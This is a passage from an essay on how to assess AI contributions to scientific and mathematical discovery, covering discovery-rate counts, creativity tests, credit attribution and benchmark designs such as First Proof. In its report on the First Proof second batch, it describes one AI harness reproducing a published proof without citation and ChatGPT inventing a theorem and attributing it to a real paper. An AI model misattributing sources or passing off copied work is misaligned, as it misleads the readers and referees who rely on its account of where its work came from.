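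The levels of autonomy can be just as unclear. The number theorist Carlo Pagano and several colleagues had proved a bound that was good enough for their paper on algorithms for making decisions under uncertainty. Aletheia then found a significantly better bound than any person or other model had found, and the published paper uses it. Feng and colleagues rated the paper H2 because they thought the human authors could have supplied the AI's part themselves. Another reader might choose C2, since the humans had tried and got only the weaker bound. Feng and colleagues could reply that the paper didn't need the better one.

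### Counting discoveries instead

Someone who doubts that experts can agree about importance can leave insight undefined and measure effects instead. METR does this in its August 2026 note. It counts any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a more efficient version of an algorithm, and looks for changes in the pace of discovery from about January 2026.

The change is clearest in security. The maintainers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts internet connections, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026, about eleven times the 2025 rate. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of them. Disclosed flaws in the Firefox browser rose from 210 in 2025 to 342 by 4 August 2026.

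But these counts treat a harmless flaw and a dangerous one alike. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws with signs of AI involvement were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security firm VulnCheck found that disclosed flaws rose by 45 per cent in the first half of 2026, while flaws that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10 per cent. Attackers may take months or years to use a flaw, so the second figure could still rise.

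METR found weaker evidence in mathematics. Monthly preprints in combinatorics nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a preprint need not contain a discovery. Green's list gives a better baseline, because mathematicians solved 13 of its problems between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. After Green's revision of December 2025, AI helped solve one problem and half of a second, and three mathematicians solved a third problem. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate, there would be three or more in seven and a half months about 11 per cent of the time.

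There are more Erdős problems, but the dates of their solutions are unreliable. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper cited on Bloom's site, although Bloom had warned against this. It found an unexplained rise in solutions in 2024, as well as one in 2026. The site can also be slow to record new solutions. *Erdős problems in the AI era* counted 576 resolved problems on 17 October, only 11 more than in early August, although OpenAI had released its hundreds of papers eleven days earlier.

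METR saw no clear acceleration in optimisation. For example, AI had contributed one small speed improvement to the chess program Stockfish, and nobody had beaten the record for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia since October 2023. METR also tracked the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work of multiplying two large square tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements since 2010, all human proofs, had lowered it by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713.

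That series is now out of date. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in November that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. This drop is about fifty times as large as those six improvements combined. Since no lower exponent is possible, the problem is solved, and the series' rate of discovery will be zero from now on.

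METR's count of solved Millennium Prize problems has changed too. In August, only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) dates the solution of the Riemann hypothesis to 20 November, which makes two. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes an OpenAI proof that settles half of a third problem, on quantum Yang–Mills theory. The Riemann hypothesis is also on Smale's list and David Hilbert's 1900 list, so a single proof raises three of METR's counts, and anyone who adds the lists together has to remove the duplicates.

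METR thinks direct tests of the models would be hard to interpret, partly because the score depends on how much computing the tester pays for. On FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in a run that cost about $20,000. By the time it had solved five, Epoch AI's attempts had cost more than $220,000 in total.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This is a share of the work, not of the discoveries, so it could rise because Claude had taken over routine projects. Anthropic also relied on ratings from its own models. The estimate would be more convincing if outside researchers had rated a sample of the same projects.

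### What a rate can and can't show

A rate of discovery shows whether people are learning more than before, whoever deserves the credit. It includes thousands of small gains that no panel would call insights, and one impressive anecdote can't distort it much. But it doesn't show why the pace changed. If people make *A* attempts in a year and a proportion *s* of them succeed, the number of discoveries is *D* = *A* × *s*. The elevenfold rise in flaws found in OpenSSL could mean that the tools became eleven times as successful, or that people searched eleven times as much with tools that were no better. Besides spending, METR lists secrecy, data quality, and how well the work suits LLMs as possible reasons some fields have accelerated more than others.

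With a criterion for insight, an evaluator can credit a single idea that has not yet affected any series, such as a new concept that nobody has used. The evaluator can also distinguish a non-obvious idea from a routine one, which is impossible with a count alone. But no number of correct verdicts gives a rate of insight if they cover only the ideas that somebody chose to announce. An evaluator could combine the criterion with a count by drawing a random sample of discoveries from each year and asking experts to judge them without knowing which involved AI. If the number of discoveries doubled while the proportion that were insights halved, the number of insights would not have changed.

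## Whose insight is it when people, search and models share the work?

Experts who judge a discovery without knowing whether AI was involved can consider only the result. Some researchers would judge all creativity by the result alone. Others also consider how the result was found, so they may judge the same theorem differently depending on how it was reached.

### The case for judging only the result

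Ritchie ignored a program's inner workings partly because we usually judge people by their work. Mathematicians credit Srinivasa Ramanujan with his theorems even though his notebooks rarely show how he found them, and referees don't ask to see a proof's failed drafts. If a panel inspects the process only when it suspects that a machine was involved, it holds machines to a stricter standard than people.

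The usual objection to crediting the machine goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On this view, the credit for anything a computer creates belongs to its programmer. Kureha (2023), in *Implications of Automating Science*, recalls Alan Turing's reply that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow from what they were taught. Kureha finds it more reasonable to object instead that creativity requires autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals, and that the AI systems used in science lack it. But a system without autonomy might still perform as well as a truly creative scientist, so Kureha concludes that someone who only wants discoveries may not need to settle whether the system is truly creative.

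### The case for looking at the process

Colton (2008), in *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, imagines an exhibition with two paintings of apparently random dots. One artist explains that each dot represents a friend, its colour shows the artist's feelings about them, and its position shows how close they are. The other artist dabbed random colours on the canvas. A visitor decides to buy the first painting but comes back a week later and can't tell which one it was. Colton thinks the visitor's preference is perfectly reasonable, although nothing visible supports it.

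A theorem is equally true however someone found it, but the process still matters for credit. A model that recites a proof from its training data may produce the same text as one that worked it out.

Colton proposes three requirements for creative software: skill, appreciation and imagination. A painter without skill would never produce anything, one without appreciation would never produce anything of value, and one without imagination would at best imitate other people. The programmer, the computer and the audience can each contribute all three, but Colton calls the software creative only if it shows all three itself. By this standard AARON, a painting program by the artist Harold Cohen, is not creative. It invents scenes and paints them skilfully, but Cohen decides each morning which pictures to keep.

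Colton says that HR, his program for mathematics, meets all three requirements. It forms new concepts, scores how interesting they are, and makes conjectures about them. One of its concepts was the refactorable number, which is divisible by the number of its divisors. For example, 9 has three divisors and is divisible by 3. Starting only from multiplication, HR found within ten minutes that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. This is true because the number of divisors divides an odd number, so it must be odd, and only perfect squares have an odd number of divisors. Colton believes this small discovery was new.

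Appreciation is the most useful of the three requirements for judging AI, because an evaluator can test it by mixing a system's good and bad ideas and asking the system to pick out the good ones. But Colton was mainly concerned with how audiences perceive software. He reports anecdotal evidence that people value pictures by The Painting Fool, another of his programs, more when they can watch it add each stroke, so a developer could make a program seem more creative by slowing it down.

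Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed a stricter test, which a machine passes only if its designer cannot account for how it produced its output. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, adds that the machine must be able to repeat the process, so a hardware fault doesn't count, and that anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources must also be unable to explain the output. Riedl also reports the objection that no machine can pass, because anyone able to build one could explain its output given enough time.

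Developers often can't explain what their neural networks do, but Selmer Bringsjord argued in an interview published as Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) that this isn't enough to pass the test when the task itself is simple. Bringsjord's example was Go, which a plain search algorithm could play perfectly with enough time and energy, so AlphaGo's mysterious moves don't count. Bringsjord would be impressed by a good novel, since nobody has an algorithm for writing one.

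This reply would rule out too much. A program that lists all possible proofs in order will eventually find a proof of any provable theorem, so by the same reasoning no proof could show creativity, including those by human mathematicians. A network that passes the Lovelace test would also stop passing if researchers later worked out how it found its answer, even though the answer would be just as good.

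Riedl's replacement test does not require the machine's output to be inexplicable. A human evaluator chooses a kind of work and a list of constraints, such as a story with an alien abduction and a talking cat, and a referee confirms that an average person could produce it. The machine passes if the evaluator judges that the work meets the constraints. This test is much easier to apply, but a machine can pass with work no better than an unskilled person's, so passing is weak evidence of insight.

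In *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (June 2026), Zeng argues that new and useful output is not enough. Zeng lists ten requirements, including that the machine represent its environment, identify a conflict that calls for action, intervene, observe the consequences and revise its view of the problem. The list also includes "human–AI co-living", which makes ethics part of creativity, but it does not include consciousness. Zeng is right that a system can offer a useful proposal without having identified the problem that makes it useful. But the list describes a responsible long-term colleague better than it describes an insight, since a mathematician who proved a great theorem and never thought about its consequences would still have had an insight.

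Both sides have a point, because they are mostly answering different questions. Whether an idea is new, valuable and non-obvious depends on the idea and on what people knew at the time. We have to look at how the idea was produced to tell whose it is and whether they could produce another like it.

### What did AM discover?

People argued about this question for a decade over AM, a program Douglas Lenat described in his Stanford thesis, *AM* (Lenat, 1976). AM started with about a hundred elementary concepts from set theory and a large body of heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to examine next. According to *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977), it rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic, and theorems such as unique factorisation.

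Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) explains some of AM's steps. One heuristic was to define a new concept when some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another. AM applied this to the ways of factorising numbers and arrived at the primes. Another heuristic was to try an operation on an interesting special case. AM restricted addition to primes, compared the sums with the even numbers, and proposed Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

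Lenat's own assessment, in the draft chapter *Evaluating AM* (1978), was more modest than the 1977 summary. AM had defined about 200 new concepts. A mathematician might reasonably have considered about 130 of them, and about two dozen were significant. The remaining 60 or 70 of the 200 were "real losers", such as an operation that tested whether two things were equal and then inserted "True" or "False" into a third.

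Lenat described two of AM's ideas as totally new and unexpected. One was the class of numbers that each have more divisors than any smaller number, but Ramanujan had already defined it in 1915. The other used Goldbach's conjecture in geometry to approximate any angle up to 180 degrees to within one degree, by adding two angles whose sizes in degrees are prime (counting 0 and 1 as primes).

Lenat saw that if he already knew an idea, he might unconsciously have written heuristics that led to it. He called the heuristics "compiled hindsight" because he had taken many of them from the practice of mathematicians. The discoveries he reported came from runs in which nobody guided the program, but that doesn't remove the influence of his knowledge on the heuristics.

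Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program AM as a case study to argue that AI researchers were building large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left others no stable base to build on. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Lenat conceded some sloppiness in his description and agreed that the field needed better reporting standards, but he defended the program.

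In the same year, Lenat and Brown reconsidered the source of AM's success in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They had first thought that AM stalled because it couldn't discover new heuristics, and that a successor could learn them the way AM had discovered concepts, but this proved much harder than they expected. They came to emphasise how AM represented its concepts, and asked where the meaning of a program's discoveries "really resides". As Dietterich (1987) summarises their explanation in *Lenat's AM program*, AM stored concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, which is so close to mathematics that small random changes to a program often produced another interesting concept. On this account, some of the credit for AM's discoveries belongs to Lisp.

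By 1987 Lenat had offered a third explanation, that AM lacked common-sense knowledge. Dietterich complained that nobody had tested any of the three. He hypothesized that AM's ways of building concepts produced so many interesting ones that even a brute-force search would have found them, with hardly any help from the heuristics. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had already provided some evidence for this by writing a set of operators that, applied by brute force, rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and other operations.

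If Dietterich was right, AM still reached the concept of prime numbers, but the credit belongs mostly to whoever chose its operators. Researchers could have settled this in the 1970s by running AM with its heuristics switched off and counting how many of the two dozen significant concepts it still found.

### Five steps in a discovery

AM is easier to judge if we divide a discovery into five steps: choosing the problem, proposing an idea, selecting among candidates, checking the chosen one and interpreting the result. The table lists these steps for AM's discovery of numbers, the paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez that people discussed on LessWrong, and FunSearch's set of 512 points.

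| Step | AM and numbers | Ghrist and colleagues | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | AM, using Lenat's heuristics | The authors, with a conjecture from the LLM | People |
| Proposing an idea | AM | The LLM, after the authors had found their own proof | The LLM, by writing programs |
| Selecting | AM, using Lenat's measures of interest | The authors | An evolutionary search |
| Checking | AM, on examples only | The authors | A computer |
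| Interpreting | Lenat | The authors | People |

Interpretation is the easiest step to overlook. AM had a test for whether two lists were equal, and a looser one for whether they were the same size. It found a way to make lists of the same size equal by replacing every element with the letter T. A list of five Ts can stand for the number five, but AM called the new concept "Bags-of-Ts". Lenat recognised the concept as numbers and named it "Numbers", which suggested more understanding than the program had. Haase points out that this was more than a philosophical problem, because AM couldn't treat its new concept as a general class and so could never use the same heuristic again.

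Autonomy matters in choosing the problem. In 2017 Guckelsberger and colleagues imagined asking a creative system why it made a decision, and then why again, until it could only answer that its programmer had told it to. But many doctoral students would soon have to answer that their supervisor had suggested the topic, and they still get credit for what they did with it.

The FACE model, from Colton, Charnley and Pease's *Computational Creativity Theory*, is the nearest thing to a standard way of recording such steps. It describes what a program did as a list of creative acts. A program can produce a concept, an expression of it (such as an example or a finished picture), an aesthetic measure for scoring results, or framing information that explains the work. It can also invent a method for producing any of these, which makes eight kinds of act. Each act has a symbol, and a bar over the symbol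 means that a person or another program performed it. The programs AM and HR get the same basic description because both produced concepts and examples but relied on people for the measures of interest.

The model also includes a measure of precision, the share of a program's outputs that score above a threshold *t* on an aesthetic measure *a*. For outputs *x*₁ to *xₙ*, this is the number with *a*(*xᵢ*) > *t*, divided by *n*. By Lenat's count, AM's precision was about 65 per cent for acceptable concepts and 12 per cent for significant ones. Colton and colleagues say that AM was more precise than HR, probably because Lenat had tuned it. Their evidence is that AM had more rules for producing concepts than it produced concepts in any session, while HR used a handful of rules to produce thousands.

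FACE is better as a record of creative acts than as a score. One of its proposed rankings calls a program more creative if it performs more kinds of act, whether or not it performs them well. Jordanous, who devised the SPECS procedure, found that FACE ranked musical improvisation programs in the opposite order to other methods of evaluation. Colton and colleagues also make no claims about its value for describing people, so anyone using it to compare human and AI work would have to adapt it first.

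A record for claims of insight could be simpler. For each of the five steps, participants would note who or what did the work and when, what they had been given, and how many candidates they produced or considered. They would need to do this as they worked, because people who know how a project ended may misremember who thought of what.

An evaluator can then check whether each step was non-obvious given what the contributor had at that point. Suppose a mathematician asks an LLM for strategies, receives 40, picks one, and turns it into a proof. The evaluator can show the same 40 to other specialists who haven't heard about the result. If nine out of ten pick the strategy the mathematician picked, the selection was routine, and any insight lies in the proposal. If only about one in 40 picks it, the mathematician did something colleagues could not easily have done. The evaluator can test the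 proposal separately by asking specialists for strategies without showing them the list.

Partial credit can be given by describing what each contributor did. For example, one can say that the LLM proposed the non-obvious idea, the mathematician recognised it, and the checking was routine. It would make no sense to say that the LLM had 40 per cent of the insight, since the discovery might have failed without any one of these steps. The description is also more informative than Google DeepMind's single grade for autonomy, which readers could reasonably disagree about for Pagano's paper.

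Recording partial contributions also makes progress easier to see. A participant in the discussion that Demski started warned against giving people all the credit until a model can do every step alone. If we do that, the final improvement will look like a sudden leap, even though the model was already doing much of what we call insight when people do it.

### One success among millions

FunSearch's LLM wrote millions of programs, and only a few of them produced the set of 512 points. Whether that was luck depends on how hard such a set is to find by chance. The eight-dimensional grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, and every pair of points lies on exactly one line of three. A random set of 512 points would contain about 3,400 complete lines on average, while a correct set contains none. A few million random guesses would have practically no chance of finding one. As one participant in Demski's discussion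 pointed out, an LLM is unlikely to guess the answer to a problem that is hard to solve but easy to verify.

Random points are too weak a comparison, however, because nobody would look for the set that way. Running the same evolutionary search with random changes to the programs instead of the LLM's suggestions would show what the LLM contributed. AM needed the same test for its heuristics.

Suppose each random change has a probability *q*₀ of success, and each suggestion from the LLM has a probability *q*. The difficulty of the problem for a blind search, measured in bits, then splits into two parts:

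log₂(1/*q*₀) = log₂(*q*/*q*₀) + log₂(1/*q*)

The first term on the right is what the LLM's proposals contributed, and the second is what selection contributed. If random changes succeed once in a trillion attempts and the LLM succeeds once in a million, the total is about 40 bits, with about 20 from the proposals and 20 from selection. If the LLM does no better than random changes, its share is zero, even if the result is impressive.

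These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes independent attempts. In an evolutionary search, later programs build on earlier ones, so a million programs from one run are not independent. It would be better to repeat the whole search many times and report how many runs reach 512. Another participant in the discussion said the result is not easy to reproduce, even though later papers have tried other LLMs and search methods.

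An idea can be an insight even if the system that produced it rarely succeeds. Lenat noted that people may also consider an incredible number of silly ideas before a sensible one, and nobody counts them. The success rate matters when someone claims the system can repeat its success, or when we want to know whether the insight lay in proposing the idea or in selecting it. For the cap set, the final selection was mechanical, because a computer can check all 130,816 pairs among the 512 points almost instantly. But when an expert has to find the good proof among a thousand plausible ones, much of the achievement may be the expert's.

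Whether a success rate is high enough to be useful also depends on how hard it is to check the answers. A system that is right once in 1,000 attempts can be very useful in mathematics if a program can reject the other 999, but it is nearly useless to a chemist who can run only ten experiments.

People who announce a discovery need to report the number of attempts even when the result is beyond doubt. A participant in Demski's discussion found the co-scientist's superbug hypothesis impressive, assuming that the five hypotheses it offered were a representative sample and not a few that people had picked from many more. If each hypothesis had a 2 per cent chance of sounding like the right answer, the chance that at least one would sound right would be about 10 per cent with five hypotheses and 87 per cent with 100.

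A useful report would give the number of problems tried, runs per problem and candidates per run, and would identify who or what rejected the failures. It should also state the rule for stopping, because if researchers keep going until something works and report only the last run, readers will see a success rate of 100 per cent.

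## Can a test of discovery be set before the answer is known?

A success rate means more if researchers fix the stopping rule before they start. They can also decide beforehand which problems to use, how much people may help and what will count as success. But the answers are hard to judge when nobody has settled the questions. Researchers have tried three designs that deal with this difficulty in different ways.

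| Design | What it controls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Solved but unpublished problems | No model can have read the solution, and referees can compare answers with a human one | A person has already found the question and knows that it has an answer |
| Backtesting on past discoveries | The outcome is on record, so hundreds of cases are available at once | Later knowledge can leak in through the training data, the prompt or the choice of cases |
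| Open questions, registered in advance | Nobody knows the answer, so nobody can give it away | Results may take years, and a failure may only mean that the question was too hard |

### Problems with unpublished solutions

Mathematicians often have proofs they haven't published yet, and the organisers of First Proof collect these results to use as test problems. In a February 2026 trial, they posted ten problems and let anyone try them for a week, so they couldn't check how much people had helped the AI systems. The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes one group of entrants who "sometimes suggested retrying strategies that appeared fruitful in earlier attempts".

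*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter second round. Each contributor supplied a problem with a proof of at most eight pages, and agreed not to discuss it with any AI system that might keep the conversation. Contributors also wrote down in advance what was new in their argument, how the proof worked and how difficult the problem was.

In April the contributors tried their problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped one candidate problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because an LLM search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the remaining ten problems. This provides a baseline with a known date, but a weak one, because it left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the organisers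 later tested.

Between 28 May and 1 June the organisers ran four systems themselves. Each got one attempt at all ten problems, with 24 hours and no human input. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work. ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built ProofCouncil, Princeton built Momus, and a team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built the third. Timeouts affected some of Momus's runs. A technical fault left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem, so there were 39 solutions to grade.

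About 30 specialists refereed the solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written which. They gave most weight to correctness but also had to say whether a solution contained new ideas or only standard techniques. A solution passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions. Referees counted a mathematical gap as minor if they would trust a specialist to fix it without checking the repair. This is a good working rule, although Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* called the threshold "somewhat murky".

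Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil produced passing solutions to six problems, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness to five each, and Momus to one, for a total of 17 passes among the 39 solutions.

### What the advance statements revealed

With these statements, we can judge more than whether the solutions were correct. Problem 5 asked whether a heat equation with random disturbances can settle into more than one long-run statistical pattern. Its contributors, who had needed four to five weeks to prove that it can't, wrote beforehand that several classical methods fail because one term in the equation is too irregular. One of these methods relies on Girsanov's theorem, a standard tool for comparing random processes. ProofCouncil found an estimate that controlled the irregular term and then used Girsanov's theorem. All three referees rated the solution essentially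 flawless, and one of its intermediate results was stronger than the contributors' own. Because the contributors had already written that the classical methods fail, nobody can easily claim in hindsight that this approach was obvious.

Problem 3 is harder to interpret. The task is to find the probabilities *p* for which a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. The contributors said their main new idea was a connection with a conjecture about sums of numbers, which let them prove the inequality for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil did not find the connection. It proved the inequality for other values, including a family that appears to be new, and the referees judged its mathematics genuinely novel. It therefore passed without the insight the contributors had in mind. On Problem 9, three systems found three different formulas, none of them the contributors' own. The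 referees accepted all three but found them somewhat contrived or unnatural.

The opposite happened on Problem 2, a variant of a question about how short a paper Möbius band can be. Richard Schwartz had published a proof answering the original question, which had been open for almost 50 years. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew that proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while somebody who didn't might need years. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike the published one. Three systems solved the variant, all by adapting the published proof. ProofCouncil followed it line by line in places and kept the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues say they would have flagged such a solution for plagiarism if a person had submitted it. Keeping a problem unpublished therefore doesn't keep its main idea out of the training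 data if that idea has already appeared in a related paper.

The statements were less useful as forecasts of difficulty. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months on the conjecture behind Problem 6, and ChatGPT solved the problem for $11. Larry Guth thought that Problem 4 had taken about two weeks of part-time work, but no system came close to solving it. ChatGPT invented a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to one of Guth's papers. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suggests in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that the unsolved problems were further from anything in the literature, and not necessarily harder.

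Even an honest estimate depends on what its writer has read. The contributors of Problem 1 needed several days to find their example, but a referee thought an expert in a related line of work could have done it in a few hours. For Problem 8, the contributors gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 40 to 50 per cent chance of completing the hardest step, and all four systems failed. If each had an independent 45 per cent chance, all four would fail about 9 per cent of the time. But three of them relied mainly on the same model, so a shared weakness could explain most of the failures.

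Each of these problems came from a question a mathematician had already asked and answered. Abouzaid and colleagues think finding good conjectures and concepts matters at least as much as proving theorems, but they admit they "do not have concrete proposals for devising experiments that would measure" whether AI systems can find them.

### The third batch

First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems in October. First Proof (2026) reports that each problem was solved by at least one system, ignoring faults of citation and exposition. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra as its main model, passed on nine. GPT-6 Astra alone passed on seven, at a total cost of $36. According to *From Solvers to Research*, the MerLean harness passed on four, Anthropic's Siege on three, and Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, on none.

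Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution passed with an average of at least 0.5. A blank answer scored zero. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system that is right with probability *q* has an expected score of *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, so it should answer only when *q* is more than one half. This rule rewards systems that can tell their correct proofs from their wrong ones. Siege left five of the problems blank.

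But First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists scores only for correctness, exposition and attribution, not for novelty, which referees had at least commented on in June. Nine passes out of ten are strong evidence that an AI system can prove research-level statements whose proofs it has never seen, but much weaker evidence of insight, because the system could have proved some of them by adapting a known argument, as happened with the Möbius band. *From Solvers to Research* also warns against pooling the two batches into one success rate, since both the problems and the scoring changed.

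Each batch can serve as a clean test only once. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a later run of another harness on the October problems. The harness's developers kept the system offline and removed the contributors' statements from the input, but a second language model graded the results by comparing them with the published answers, without reviewing the proofs. First Proof plans a new batch for January 2027.

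### Going back to before a discovery

Backtesting, a term from finance, means trying a strategy on past data. The most ambitious version for discoveries, which Barkeshli and colleagues mentioned for mathematics, uses a model trained only on texts from before a breakthrough. General relativity is a popular example. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, so the training texts would include nothing written later.

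The result would depend heavily on the model's exact training cutoff. By 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann had published a draft theory that described gravity by the geometry of space and time. A model that had read it would only need to find the correct equations, whereas a model with a cutoff of 1904 would have to discover special relativity first. Asking the model whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time would give away most of the idea. The evaluator would also have to count the other theories of gravity that the model proposed.

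Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, controlled what models learned on a much smaller scale. They focused on "monofacts", statements that occur exactly once in the training data. Suppose 1,000 documents contain one statement each, and 200 of those statements occur only once. By a standard estimate, the chance that the next document will contain a new statement is about 200/1,000, or 20 per cent. A model whose probabilities match the data must then give roughly that much probability to statements it has never seen, some of which are discoveries and others falsehoods.

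The researchers assume that discoveries come from a "frontier" of candidates that the evidence makes plausible without settling. If each candidate has a probability between α and β of being true, the expected ratio of true to false statements that the model produces from the frontier lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). With both at one half, the model makes one discovery for each falsehood, and with both at one tenth, it makes one for every nine. They also prove that, with high probability, the expected chance of a discovery is at most

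β(μ + *e* + *s*),

where μ is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents, *e* measures how badly the model's probabilities match the data, and *s* is a sampling error that shrinks as the training set grows.

To test this, they trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects, and varied the proportion of monofacts in the training sets. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a target from data that appeared after the models' cutoffs. A higher proportion of monofacts led to more discoveries in both fields and in two families of models, and the variety of the training data did not explain the difference. Because the researchers changed the training data themselves, this is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of existing models would be. But the discoveries were new only to the models, and may have been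 obvious to a chemist. Exact matching also gives no credit for a good formula that nobody has recorded. The theory gives test designers a reason to count false proposals as well as true ones, since a model that goes beyond its training data will produce both.

### Solving a problem or finding the published answer?

Researchers can also backtest existing models on papers that appeared after the training cutoff. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to turn the abstracts of 1,214 papers from a 2025 machine learning conference into problem statements that left out the solution. Other LLMs proposed solutions without searching the literature and revised them after criticism. An LLM judge decided whether each proposal would work and whether it matched the published solution. The models succeeded on more than 70 per cent of the problems but strictly rediscovered the published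 solution on fewer than 19 per cent.

Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine problem-solving. The gap makes it unlikely that the models were reciting the papers, but a proposal that differs from the published solution may still be another textbook method, or may not work. In a blind comparison on problems from 2026, 20 researchers judged the LLM's proposal a better solution than the published one in 73.5 per cent of cases and more original in 65.2 per cent, excluding ties. They were judging written proposals, though, and in Si's study the scores of AI ideas fell once people had carried them out. The models did badly when a solution required an analogy from another field, the kind of connection Dwarkesh Patel had asked for.

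*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested whether agents could follow a whole investigation. Cui turned 30 neuroscience papers into trees of topics, studies and results. An agent proposes what to investigate next, designs a study, reads the result the paper reported, and finally draws conclusions. Even the best models explored less than 40 per cent of the subtopics, and all of them scored below 0.3 out of 1 for their conclusions. The models did worse on papers published after their training cutoffs, and Cui suggests that some of their apparent competence on older papers was memory.

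That is plausible, but the later papers may also have been harder. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by giving the same papers to two models with different training cutoffs. Suppose the older model scores 0.30 on papers from 2024 and 0.20 on papers from 2025, which it can't have been trained on. The newer model, which could have been trained on both sets, scores 0.32 and 0.30. Its score drops by 0.02 on the later papers, compared with 0.10 for the older model, so about 0.08 of the older model's drop would be due to not having been trained on them.

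InquiTree can also miss originality, because it accepts a proposed step only if the wording is close enough to a step in the paper. An agent with a better idea than the neuroscientists would receive hints until it returned to their approach. AInstein avoids this by scoring success and rediscovery separately, and any backtest of insight should do the same.

### Do later scientists take up the question?

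A backtest can also evaluate the questions a system generates, which First Proof leaves out. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, gave a system 2,512 astronomy papers published by the end of 2020 and had it generate questions from them. Nobody could edit the questions afterwards. For each question, a program then found the eight most similar papers from 2021 to 2026, and a judge decided whether astronomers had answered it, made progress on it, posed it themselves or ignored it. The judge also recorded whether later evidence had supported or refuted the question's premise. One of the first ten questions challenged a report of unusually little water on the planet HD 209458b, and three later analyses refuted that report.

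Attention from later scientists is a poor criterion by itself, because a broad question about a popular subject will nearly always get some. Scientists later took up all ten questions in some way, but in the larger experiment they also took up 73 per cent of the questions that a program had made by filling templates at random. They took up 96 per cent of the questions from an LLM prompted directly, yet later papers answered only 15 per cent of that LLM's questions and refuted the premise of none. Methods that first looked for gaps or conflicts in the evidence did better, because later papers answered 39 per cent of their questions and refuted the premise of 13 per cent.

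Mao repeated the test with four cutoffs between 2010 and 2024, the last of which left only papers the LLM could not have read. Later papers answered about the same share of the LLM's questions before and after its training cutoff, and that share was no higher than for random templates. Mao concludes that the LLM remembered which topics would matter but had no specific foresight. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the LLM's questions attracted just as much attention in the period after its training. It may have been good at writing questions broad enough for some later paper to touch on.

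The labels are unreliable. Two people who independently labelled 90 cases agreed with a kappa of only 0.17, while the leading LLM judges reached 0.60 with one another. Checking the judges only against each other would have made the labels seem far more reliable than they are. The main comparisons between methods held up under three different judges, but the verdict on any one question is weak evidence. Judging a question by what happened later removes the need to predict its future, but people still disagree about whether a given paper answered it.

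### Questions that are still open

Mao has also frozen 200 questions from four generators, dated 17 August 2026, to be scored against literature published from 2027 to 2030. No model can have had access to the answers, and Mao can't choose cases that favour one of the methods. But the results won't be available before 2031, by which time the generators will be long out of date.

Mathematicians may not have to wait so long, since a referee or a proof checker can assess a solution as soon as it exists. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) proposes drawing open conjectures at random, so that neither developers nor enthusiasts decide which cases people hear about. *ProofCouncil* (2026) also reports a test on open problems. One of the system's developers had submitted a problem to the collection, so the team sent its solution to three outside experts, who judged it new and probably correct.

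A system's failure to prove an open conjecture is hard to interpret, because the conjecture may be false, unprovable or out of reach of current mathematics. It helps to include problems that have been solved but whose solutions are unpublished. If the system solves most of these but none of the open ones, the evaluator at least knows that it was working properly and could handle research mathematics.

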